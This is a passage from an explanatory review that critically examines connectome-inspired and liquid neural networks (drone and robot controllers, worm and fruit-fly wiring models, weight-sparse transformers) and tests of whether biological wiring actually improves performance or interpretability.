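| Predicting a simulated walker's movements, squared error | 0.662 | 0.643 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

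The paper's headline claim is that the CfC is one to five orders of magnitude faster than models based on differential equations. On the intensive-care data, it trained about 160 times as fast as an ODE-RNN. But it was only about 4 to 10 times as fast in these tests as the LTC networks it was meant to replace.

The change also made the units harder to interpret. Most parameters in an LTC network describe a single synapse. In a CfC, shared layers mix the incoming signals before they reach any unit, so few parameters have such a direct meaning. Hasani and colleagues recommend CfCs where interpretability matters, but speculate that cause and effect may be easier to infer from networks that keep the differential equation.

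The saliency maps published to show how the CfC drove describe the encoder. All the networks tested in the car, including the LSTM and a purely convolutional network, kept to their lane on a one-kilometre private road at 30 kilometres per hour. The test is good evidence that a small core is enough for lane keeping, but no evidence that it does this better than the other networks.

### Flying to a target in unfamiliar places

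The group moved from cars to drones in 2021, at first in simulation. MIT CSAIL's announcement of that work, *These neural networks know what they’re doing*, reports that NCPs did about as well as other networks on simple tasks in good weather and better on hard ones, such as chasing a moving object through rain. Hasani says in it that the networks reason causally, and that "we can know and point out how they function and make decisions".

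*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on real drones. A pilot flew a drone towards targets in a wood while it recorded camera images and the pilot's commands. The researchers trained each network to imitate the pilot, using these recordings and artificial sequences made by cropping single images so that the target seemed to move to the centre and grow. An encoder reduced each image to 128 features, which a recurrent network turned into flight commands.

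In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of its view for 10 seconds. The table gives the share of 40 flights that succeeded in each place. The patio also had other chairs, some of them red. The CfC had the same sparse four-layer layout as the NCP.

| Network | Training wood | Another part of the wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
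|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |

Two other designs never exceeded 50%. Chahine and colleagues conclude that only liquid networks, both LTC and CfC, are this robust. The results support this for the CfC, which beat the LSTM on the lawn and the patio by more than chance variation between flights can explain. But the NCP, which is closer to the 2020 driving controller, did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. The researchers also seem to have flown only one trained network of each design, so we can learn little from 40 flights about how much the results would vary between training runs.

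When the drone started 20 metres from the chair, twice the usual distance, the CfC succeeded in 9 of 10 flights, the NCP in 5 and the LSTM in none. The CfC also completed 14 of 20 courses with three chairs (70%), compared with 30% for the LSTM. On these courses, a hand-written rule detected that the drone had reached a chair when a bright patch in the saliency map exceeded a certain size. The rule then took control and flew the drone upwards until the chair was out of view. The saliency map was therefore useful in practice, but some of the success on whole courses came from this rule rather than the network.

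Chahine and colleagues explain the networks' behaviour mainly through saliency maps, which show what each network's encoder responds to. In some flights, however, the LSTM's encoder highlighted the right chair while the drone flew off or headed for another object. The researchers suggest that the encoder and the recurrent network may have learned representations that do not match. The maps are therefore not enough to predict what the drone will do, and the researchers do not report what single neurons contributed.

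The causal argument is that the LTC equation has the form of a dynamic causal model, which can represent the effects of outside interventions. But the equation has this form before any training, so this form alone does not guarantee that the network learns the right cause. The NCP failed in 19 of its 40 flights on the patio.

### From simulation to a real drone

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) trained drone controllers entirely in a photorealistic simulation of one room. The drone had to approach a coloured ball, then turn left if the ball was red and right if it was blue. A convolutional encoder fed into 34 CfC neurons.

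Because a CfC's formula includes elapsed time, Quach and colleagues could train one version on images at irregular intervals, with rates between 1 and 10 per second. They trained other versions at a steady rate. The LSTM cannot account for irregular intervals, so they trained it at 3 images per second, close to the rate on the real drone. The table gives success rates for a single target.

| Network and training images | Simulated room | Real room | Outdoor lawn |
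|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 per second | 79% | 55% | not tested |
| CfC, 9 per second | 64% | 55% | not tested |
| LSTM, 3 per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the CfC and the LSTM that were both trained at 3 images per second. They did about equally well in the simulated room, but the CfC succeeded far more often in the real one. It is unclear how much of this difference came from the type of neuron, because the LSTM had just over 300,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as the CfC. A smaller LSTM might have transferred better.

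By the same ratio, the CfC had about 12,000 parameters, or roughly 350 per neuron, compared with 56 per neuron in the 2020 driving circuit. The networks had therefore grown more than their neuron counts suggest. Quach and colleagues judged the networks by how well the drone flew and did not assign roles to the 34 neurons.

### Small networks as parts of larger controllers

More recent work often uses liquid networks for one job within a larger system. Stănușoiu (2025), in *Modeling system dynamics In partially-observable environments using biologically-inspired recurrent neural networks*, put LTC and CfC networks inside TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the results of actions and uses those predictions to plan. The liquid networks summarised past observations and actions. The combined system handled noisy sensors much better than TD-MPC2 alone. One version learned to swing up an acrobot, a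 two-part pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, in conditions where TD-MPC2 alone did not.

In *LiquidMPPI* (2026), LTC and CfC networks predict how a drone's velocity and orientation will change, and a separate planner uses these predictions to choose commands. An engineer who completely understood such a network would know what motion it predicts, but would still have to examine the planner to learn why the drone turned.

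Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, think this supporting role suits liquid networks best. They find the evidence strongest for lane keeping and visual navigation in unfamiliar places, but insufficient for long tasks, complex manipulation or formal safety guarantees. They also distinguish tracing signals through a network from having an explanation that a person can understand. Sparse wiring helps with tracing but does not by itself provide an explanation.

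### A worm circuit inside a robot arm's controller

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, went back to the worm's actual wiring. They took an existing simulation of 136 of its neurons (15 sensory neurons, 41 interneurons and 80 motor neurons), with 1,115 chemical synapses and 786 electrical ones. The simulation models each neuron in several sections, with its shape and 14 families of ion channels. Qian and colleagues never trained this circuit. They used it unchanged for every task and trained the parts around it:

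1. A convolutional encoder turns four camera images into 15 numbers, which set the electrical currents injected into the 15 sensory neurons.
2. The simulated circuit runs, and the voltages of its 80 motor neurons form its output.
3. A trained layer scales and shifts these voltages, depending on what the encoder sees.
4. A decoder combines the result with the encoder's visual features and plans eight movements. The arm makes four of them before the process starts again.

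They compared this controller with an NCP and with two widely used methods for learning from demonstrations, ACT (an action-chunking transformer) and diffusion policy. The four simulated tasks were pushing a coffee cup, hammering, opening a door and assembling parts. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the tasks, with 50 attempts at each.

| Condition | Worm circuit | ACT | Diffusion policy | NCP |
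|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 92–100% | 94–100% | 28–100% | 52–100% |
| Noise in the images | 90–100% | 0–26% | 28–100% | 8–46% |
| Changed lighting | 82–98% | 80–88% | 14–96% | 12–80% |
| Changed background | 80–88% | 86% | 0–48% | 4–56% |

In simulation, the worm circuit's large advantage over ACT came from the tests with image noise. ACT did about as well without disturbance and with a changed background. When a real arm had to push a cup, the worm circuit succeeded in 18 of 20 normal attempts, compared with 16 for ACT and 14 for diffusion policy. Its lead grew when the researchers turned off lights (15 successes, compared with 8 for ACT and 0 for diffusion policy) or moved the objects (15, compared with 9 and 6).

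Qian and colleagues also replaced the worm circuit with other networks, including an LSTM and a transformer, without changing the design of the surrounding parts. None of the replacements succeeded in more than 45% of attempts on the real arm, so the circuit contributes something that they do not.

The worm circuit may contribute less than Qian and colleagues claim, because visual information can also reach the decoder without passing through the circuit. The circuit might help mainly by responding so weakly to image noise that it gives the decoder a steady signal, while the replacements pass the noise on. Noise changed the speed of the circuit's activity much less (0.03 on the paper's scale) than that of the replacements (0.28 to 0.62), which is consistent with this. One could test this explanation by holding the motor neurons' output at its average value. If the arm still worked and resisted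 noise, the circuit would not be doing the sensorimotor computation that Qian and colleagues attribute to it. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the wiring from that of the cells, because none of the replacements was a rewired version of the circuit with the same detailed neurons.

Qian and colleagues call the circuit's dynamics interpretable. Their analysis reduces the activity of all 80 motor neurons to three combined signals and tracks those, but it doesn't explain what any named neuron does for the arm.

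### When the task suits the circuit

A simulated swimmer is a much better match for the circuit. It has six links connected by five joints, which it bends to push itself through fluid. *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (2022) points out that the best way for it to swim is much like the worm's, with a wave that travels from head to tail. The controller receives the joint angles, so it needs no image encoder.

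Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, built a controller from the worm's circuit for crawling forward. In the worm, B-type motor neurons sense a bend further forward in the body, excite the muscles on the same side and, through other neurons, inhibit those on the opposite side. The controller repeats this arrangement at every joint. For the upper (dorsal) side, and leaving out the optional signals for steering and speed, the equations are:

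B_dorsal = f(p × dorsal bend of the joint ahead)

M_dorsal = f(s × B_dorsal + c × B_ventral)

*B* is the activity of the motor neuron, *M* is the activity of the muscle, and *f* sets negative values to zero. The ventral side has the same equations with the sides exchanged. The joint's acceleration is the difference between the two muscles' activities, each limited to 1. The weights *p* and *s* must stay positive, and *c* must stay negative. The first joint has no joint ahead of it, so an oscillator drives it through a fourth weight.

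Before training, the weights are 1, 1 and −1. If the joint ahead has a dorsal bend of 0.4, B_dorsal is 0.4 and B_ventral is 0. The dorsal muscle's activity is then 0.4, and the ventral muscle's is 0 because the inhibition would push it below zero. The joint therefore starts to bend the same way as the joint ahead. Repeated along the body, this produces a travelling wave, and the swimmer moves fairly well before any training.

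All the joints share the same four weights, and after training the controller performed about as well as an ordinary network with 73,226. But an ordinary network does not need that many. The reward per parameter reported by Bhattasali and colleagues implies rewards of about 890 for the worm-based controller, 930 for the largest ordinary network, 860 for one with 746 parameters and 450 for one with 74. An ordinary network therefore needs hundreds of parameters to do about as well, still roughly a hundred times as many as the worm-based controller.

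The controller also worked on bodies with more or fewer joints without further training because, unlike a fully connected network, it has a repeated unit whose copies can be added or removed.

Its interpretability comes from the design. Bhattasali and colleagues showed videos of the units' activity but did not test whether people understood the controller better. Still, anyone can use the equations to predict the effect of an intervention. If *p* is zero, for example, the controller can drive only the first joint, and the wave should not travel. The wiring of the driving NCP does not allow comparable predictions, because its neurons acquire their roles in training.

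Much of the controller's success comes from knowledge its builders supplied. They chose the signs of the weights and gave the oscillator a fixed rhythm of 60 time steps. When they let training choose the signs, the sparse controller failed to learn, but it learned to swim about as well as the original once they also restored all the missing connections. Sparse wiring was therefore not necessary for good swimming, and in this case it worked only with the right signs.

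### Sparse language models without a connectome

The worm-based studies rarely measure how much capability a network loses as it becomes easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI measured this loss in networks with no biological wiring in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

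The researchers then measured how many connections a model needs for a particular job. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task while every other unit was held at its average activity. In sparse models, these circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the units in the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

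The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (points where a signal is read, processed or written) and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates a quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the closing mark must go.

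Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had built into the model is a harder test of an explanation than any published for the driving or drone networks.

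The measurements also show that, if the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, because each unit has fewer connections. Adding units can thus make a network easier to interpret, whereas NCPs were designed to have few units.

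Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. Explaining each of three circuits in detail took a researcher about a day, even though the models were small and the team had chosen circuits that looked simple. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but those of the bracket circuit have 283, and another 1,217 belong to components the team left out of its explanation.

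To get around the amount of compute sparse models need, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with trained layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons worked less well.

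*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

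## Networks built on the whole fly connectome, 2024–2026

Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers with far more units than any worm-based controller, and people could still explain parts of them. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers used maps of the fruit fly's nervous system to try something similar with biological wiring, in networks of about 45,000 to 172,000 neurons.

### Maps with more than 100,000 neurons

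Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of a female fly. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, counted 139,255 neurons and 2.7 million connections in it, excluding the weakest connections. The map stops at the neck, so it does not include the neurons that move the legs.

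In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped a male fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. The map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and about 25.6 million connections. It has many more connections than the map of the female brain, mainly because it includes weak ones. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain point out that researchers can now link what the fly sees, hears and smells to its motor neurons.

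Software now does most of the tracing that White and Southgate did with coloured pens, but people still spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the male map. Although they found almost every neuron, many of the finest branches remain unattached. Berg and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, that only 40.1% of the detected synaptic connections have both ends on a corrected neuron. Synapse counts from the map are therefore underestimates, and some weak connections are probably missing.

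The fly's wiring is also much sparser than the worm's. Its 25.6 million connections are about 0.09% of all possible connections, compared with almost 3% in the worm. Even so, a network that uses the male fly's map as a mask has more than 10,000 times as many weights to learn as one that uses the worm's chemical synapses.

### Flyvis: 45,669 neurons and 734 parameters

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the early stages of fly vision. They built the model, known as flyvis after its software, by merging two partial reconstructions rather than using a complete map. They assumed that the same wiring repeats in 721 columns, one behind each facet of the eye. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections.

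With simplified symbols, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows this equation:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ) + light input

The connectome fixes *n*, the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, which is zero for most pairs. The sign *s* comes from separate measurements of the genes for transmitters and receptors. Training sets the rest: a time constant τ and a resting voltage *R* for each cell type, and a strength per synapse *a* for each connected pair of types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore always twice as strong as five, whatever the value of *a*.

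All neurons of a type share their parameters in flyvis, so it has only 734 parameters to learn, fewer than the 1,065 in the 19-neuron driving circuit. Sharing also makes flyvis easier to study, because a person has to understand 64 types of neuron instead of 45,669 individual neurons.

The researchers trained flyvis to estimate optic flow, meaning the direction and speed of movement at each point in a video. They fed clips from an animated film to the model's photoreceptors, and a small trained decoder converted the neurons' activity into an estimate. The decoder receives only the activity at a single moment, so the fly circuit has to detect the motion, a safeguard the driving networks lacked.

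### How well flyvis predicted real neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model without recordings of neural activity, then compared the ten that performed best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark edges, while the neurons that feed them have no preferred direction. The models also made errors, such as wrongly predicting how the Tm4 neuron responds to brief flashes.

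Untrained models with the full wiring but random parameters still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light well, so the connections and their signs account for most of that success. These models predicted direction selectivity poorly. Trained models built with only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, also performed poorly. Other researchers have since tested rewired versions of flyvis, which is a stricter check on the role of the wiring.

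The researchers could also trace how a T4 neuron detects motion. The T4c subtype, which prefers upward movement, receives fast excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 neurons near its centre and slower inhibition from Mi4 neurons above them. When a bright edge moves up, the excitation arrives before the inhibition. When the edge moves down, it passes the Mi4 neurons first, so their delayed inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it. This account agrees with experiments on living flies and explains the cell's behaviour by the currents it receives, rather than only by a correlation.

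Not every trained version worked this way. In some, T4c preferred upward movement, in others downward, and in a third group it had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the upward group, which is the correct one, beat the next best by less than half a percent. The downward group had also swapped the roles of Mi4 and Mi9, another inhibitory input. Networks with identical wiring and almost identical performance can therefore work in opposite ways. But one recording from a living T4c neuron is enough to rule out the downward group, which also settles what Mi4 and Mi9 do.

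Sparse wiring should make such ambiguity less common, because it leaves fewer connection strengths to guess. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching units. The median correlation was 0.85 when the original had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. This is some of the best evidence that knowing a sparse wiring diagram helps to identify what units do, although the test networks had none of the loops that are common in the fly's brain.

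### Relearning every connection for sums and sentences

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the entire male map as a mask and trained one weight for each of its 25,582,938 connections. At every step, each neuron's activity *h* changes as follows:

new hᵢ = ½hᵢ + ½ tanh(uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here *u* is the neuron's input from the task, *w* is the trained weight scaled down for neurons with many incoming connections, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A major strength of the design is that fixed rules feed in the task and read out the answer, so no trained encoder or readout could solve the task in the network's place.

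The network discards most other biological information, including synapse counts and transmitters, and its weights start at random values. A neuron that inhibits all its partners in the fly can excite some and inhibit others in the network.

In the first task, the network adds two whole numbers whose sum is at most 100. The digits activate fixed groups of neurons, the network runs for 64 steps, and each possible answer has its own group of 32 output neurons. Cho and colleagues trained it on 3,584 sums and tested it on 792 others. They put both orders of a sum, such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38, in the same set, so the network could not pass the test by swapping the numbers in a sum it had seen in training.

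They trained a separate copy to describe touches, tastes, movements and pressures on the fly's legs, using 100 English words. The signals enter through 2,837 neurons that serve as leg sensors in the animal. For example, the network might receive strong pressure on the right middle leg, then weak movement on the right front leg. Each test item includes a scene like this, the same scene in reverse order, and a description of each. The network passes if it gives each correct pairing of scene and description a higher probability than either incorrect one. Random guessing would pass one time in six.

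For comparison, the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number coming into and going out of each neuron the same. Fewer than 0.6% of the original connections remained.

| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired networks |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, average accuracy | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Addition, range across runs | 78.8–99.1% | 63.6–72.5% |
| Language, average over four choices of input and output neurons | 61.6% | 44.2% |
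| Language, original choice of input and output neurons | 71.4% | 46.6% (20 networks, best 58.9%) |

The fly's wiring clearly beat the shuffled versions, and on addition its worst run beat their best. The size of its advantage in language is less certain. The researchers tested four rewired networks with every choice of neurons for words and outputs. The fly's wiring led those four by 26 percentage points with the original choice, which the researchers had used to develop their method, and by 12 to 16 points with three other choices. The smaller lead is probably a fairer estimate.

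The advantage may not depend on which particular neurons connect. In the fly, about 30% of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% in the rewired networks. Signals in the fly also take longer routes from the sensors to the output neurons. A rewired network with as many two-way connections as the fly might do just as well, and Cho and colleagues propose tests of this kind.

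The results are also not evidence that a fly's brain is a good design for arithmetic or language. The only network without fly-like sparsity was a fully connected one with the same number of weights but only 5,058 units. It is a poor benchmark because it failed to learn the language task, scoring 8.7%, which is below chance.

Another check shows that the language network used its sensory signals. When the researchers replaced each scene's signals with those of another scene, the network's score on a smaller set of items fell from 60.9% to 19.3%. It used a signal's duration more than its speed. When the researchers changed only the duration, the network ranked the right description higher for both versions in 59% of cases, compared with 4% when they changed only the speed.

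Cho and colleagues do not explain how the network adds. The neurons' biological names are unlikely to help explain this, because training can change the strength and sign of any connection, and the neurons used for digits and answers have unrelated roles in the fly.

### Running the wiring without training

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a model from a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They used the map's synapse counts and predicted signs (excitatory or inhibitory) without training the network. Each model neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage rises above −45 millivolts. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neurons in proportion to the number of synapses, and about 160 excitatory synapses from one neuron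 are enough to make the receiving neuron fire.

All these values come from the brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The model's one adjustable number was the strength of a synapse, which Shiu and colleagues set so that sugar would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

Minnick and colleagues set criteria for 15 pathways with known functions before stimulating each one. A pathway passed if the signal reached its target, the effect largely vanished when they shuffled the wiring, and the response matched the animal's. Seven passed, including those for escaping an approaching object and for suppressing feeding in response to bitter tastes. Four more worked only partly or under special conditions, and four failed. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of their target's input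 synapses.

Some of the seven passes are less impressive than others. The sugar pathway passed, but Shiu and colleagues had chosen the synapse strength with that pathway in mind. Two steering pathways passed because they increased activity in the leg neurons on the stimulated side. This turns the simulated body away from that side, whereas a living fly turns towards it. When the researchers added background activity to the network, the effect of one of these pathways, the neuron DNa02, reversed as it should, but the reversed effect narrowly missed their threshold.

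They then connected the network to a simulated body and released 20 virtual flies in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour in total.

| Condition | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

A hand-written rule steered the fly by comparing the odour on the two sides of its head. The network supplied only the valence, a value that set how strongly the fly turned and whether it turned towards or away from the odour. The valence comes from the outputs of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. It is the activity of the outputs that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. The very large gap between the original and rewired networks therefore does not mean that the connectome steered the fly.

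The total activity of these outputs stayed between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per step in every run with the original wiring. When the researchers disabled the mushroom body and fixed the valence at 1.44, the fly again reached every source in a test arena, so a constant could replace 4,608 neurons. The original wiring was needed to produce a suitable value, but Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the connectome computed the turn.

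To simulate learning, the researchers weakened certain synapses onto the mushroom-body outputs, imitating the effect of dopamine during punishment. The valence changed from 1.41 to −0.33, and none of the 20 trained flies reached the odour. But the simulated flies also wrongly learned to avoid the odour when it was absent during the punishment. About two thirds of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which represent odours, were active even without an odour, whereas 5 to 10% respond to one in a living fly. After the researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, only flies that had received the odour and the punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

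The researchers also disabled the mushroom body to check that it had a specific role. The fly could still walk but found none of the three odour sources in a test arena. When they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, it found 2.55 on average. The map lacks electrical synapses, so the escape neuron could not activate its jump muscle until the researchers added a connection to represent one.

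### Flies that play video games

Within days of the male map's publication in September 2026, programmers were using it in video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* covered versions of *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. According to Gizmodo (2026), the *Doom* programmer told followers that each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the program converts neural activity into game controls, and damage triggers two dopamine cells. In a video of the *Mario* project, the character repeatedly bumps into walls.

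In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The maker of a *Beat Saber* demonstration had said that it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others, and Mineault noted that it hardly used the visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or retrained its connections, which in his view made the connectome "beside the point".

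A trained readout can make almost any wiring look capable. Brunton and Abe (2026) even used one with a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk. A programmer could test what the fly's wiring contributes to a game by shuffling or silencing the network, retraining the encoder and readout in the same way, and seeing whether the score falls.

### What people can still read at this size

Cell types are the most useful units of explanation in these networks. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicted from the wiring alone that six types of visual neuron help the fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of what it sees. Because cells of one type have similar connections, Seung could describe each type instead of each neuron. Recordings are still needed to confirm such predictions.

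Berg and colleagues used maximum flow to find the main routes through the whole nervous system from each sense to each group of muscles. Hasani and colleagues had applied the same calculation to the tap-withdrawal circuit. One route from smell to the front legs passes through a neuron called DNp44. Its strongest inputs on this route come from cells that sense dry air, and odour-sensing neurons lie further upstream. Berg and colleagues suggest that DNp44 carries information about humidity and that smells may control whether that information is passed on. Because maximum flow ignores whether synapses excite or inhibit, it produces only hypotheses about what a path does.

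A large network can be explained in parts only if the parts are fairly independent. Studies of the wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly's brain, which suggests that its parts may not be independent. But Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, modelled the activity that the wiring would produce and found that small, separate groups of neurons described it best. Stimulating one group in the model had little effect on the others. They note that only experiments on living flies can establish how far signals spread.

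Nobody has produced a unit-by-unit account of a network this large. One person spending ten minutes on each neuron in the male map would need about 14 working years to go through it once, without looking at individual connections. Correcting the map took even longer, but researchers can reuse a map, while an account of a trained network might apply to only one set of weights. Cho and colleagues' four addition networks had identical wiring but scored between 79% and 99%, and nobody knows whether any two of them add in the same way.

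## Tests of whether the biological wiring matters, 2021–2026

Cho and colleagues' network was best at addition with the fly's wiring, but networks with shuffled connections still got most sums right. Training can make many different wirings do the same task, so success is weak evidence that the animal's wiring helped. To show that the connectome helped, researchers need to compare the network with one that differs only in its wiring, and train and test both in the same way.

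A null model keeps some properties of the biologically wired network and randomises the rest. If the biologically wired network does better, the difference could come from any of the randomised properties but not from the shared ones.

### Ways to scramble a connectome

The simplest null model is a naive random graph, which keeps the real network's number of neurons and connections but places the connections at random. It lacks hubs, the few neurons in a real nervous system that have far more partners than most. Hasani and colleagues compared the retrained tap-withdrawal circuit with ten random circuits close to this type.

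Degree-preserving rewiring is stricter, because every neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. It repeatedly picks two connections that have no neuron in common and exchanges their targets. For example, a network might have a sensory neuron A, two interneurons B and C, and a motor neuron D, with the connections A→B, B→A, A→C and C→D. Exchanging the targets of A→B and C→D produces A→D and C→B. The rules permit this swap because neither new connection existed before and neither links a neuron to itself.

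| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | A→B, B→A, A→C, C→D | A→D, B→A, A→C, C→B |
| Outgoing connections of A, B, C and D | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Incoming connections of A, B, C and D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Shortest route from A to D | Two steps, through C | One step |
| Loop | A→B→A | A→C→B→A |

Each neuron still has the same number of connections after the swap, but the signal from the sensor now reaches the motor neuron directly, and a loop of two neurons has become a loop of three. In a real connectome, researchers make thousands or millions of such swaps. If the original network then outperforms the rewired one, the difference may come from route lengths or loops, but not from hubs, because both networks have the same hubs.

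Weight shuffling keeps every connection in place but randomly reassigns the strengths among them. If four connections have 9, 1, 4 and 2 synapses, a shuffled version might have 2, 9, 1 and 4. This tests whether it matters which connections are strong.

Random rewiring does not account for the distance between neurons, so it creates many more long fibres than the animal has. Long fibres take up space and use energy. Length-preserving rewiring avoids adding them by moving synapses only between pairs of neurons that are about equally far apart.

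### Worm wiring used to recognise pictures

In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher, Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained a network wired like a male worm's nervous system to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. An encoder with random weights fed each image into 136 sensory neurons. Activity circulated for 25 steps among the network's 369 neurons and reached 134 muscle connectors, and an output layer converted their activity into one of ten answers. For comparison, they also connected the same number of neurons at random.

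The worm network recognised about 93% of the digits, and the random version did about as well. With ordinary training, the difference between them was far from statistically significant on both sets of images. Pircher and colleagues conclude that biological structure does not help a network learn better than random structure. The result is more telling because their null model was naive, and the worm's wiring did not outperform even that easy baseline. However, in at least some runs, connections outside the chosen structure stayed active with random weights, so the wiring may have constrained the networks less than it seems.

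Two later studies are more favourable to the worm's wiring. *ElegansNet* (2023), a short report from the University of Salerno, compared image networks built on the worm's connectome with randomly wired ones. Of the random networks, only small-world graphs, in which neighbours cluster together and a few steps link any two units, performed similarly. This suggests that clustering and short paths matter more than the particular connections. But the report gives an accuracy of 99.99% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which leaves almost no room for one wiring to outperform another.

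*Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (Arya and Lee, 2026) used the same photographs. Arya and Lee repeated the wiring of 277 worm neurons from layer to layer in a five-layer network, with separate weights each time. Both the whole worm network and a random selection of 131 of its neurons did better than its 131-neuron frontal part. Arya and Lee take the whole network's advantage over the frontal part as a sign that evolved architectures are efficient, but the random selection had an advantage too, and it is not a circuit that evolution shaped.

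Sparsity may explain this better. Neighbouring neurons connect to each other more often than distant ones, so the frontal part is probably denser than the random selection. Arya and Lee found that sparser networks did better among artificial graphs without communities. Fully connected networks misclassified 33.3% of the photographs, and the best sparse graphs, which also had some community structure, improved on this by 5.3%. But when Arya and Lee used eight layers instead of five, every graph with communities that they tried did worse than a fully connected network.

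### The worm's crawling circuit on suitable and unsuitable tasks

*Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* tested the worm's crawling circuit on the simulated swimmer, which moves much like a worm, and on tasks unrelated to what the circuit evolved for, such as recognising photographs.

For the swimmer, the researchers also built a network that kept only the circuit's numbers of neurons and synapses and its ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons. Even without the circuit's specific connections, this network scored 146.4, about 50% higher than a fully connected network with the same number of neurons, which scored 96.2. A sparse network with a randomly chosen density and ratio scored 63.7. The researchers consider the exact circuit better than all three.

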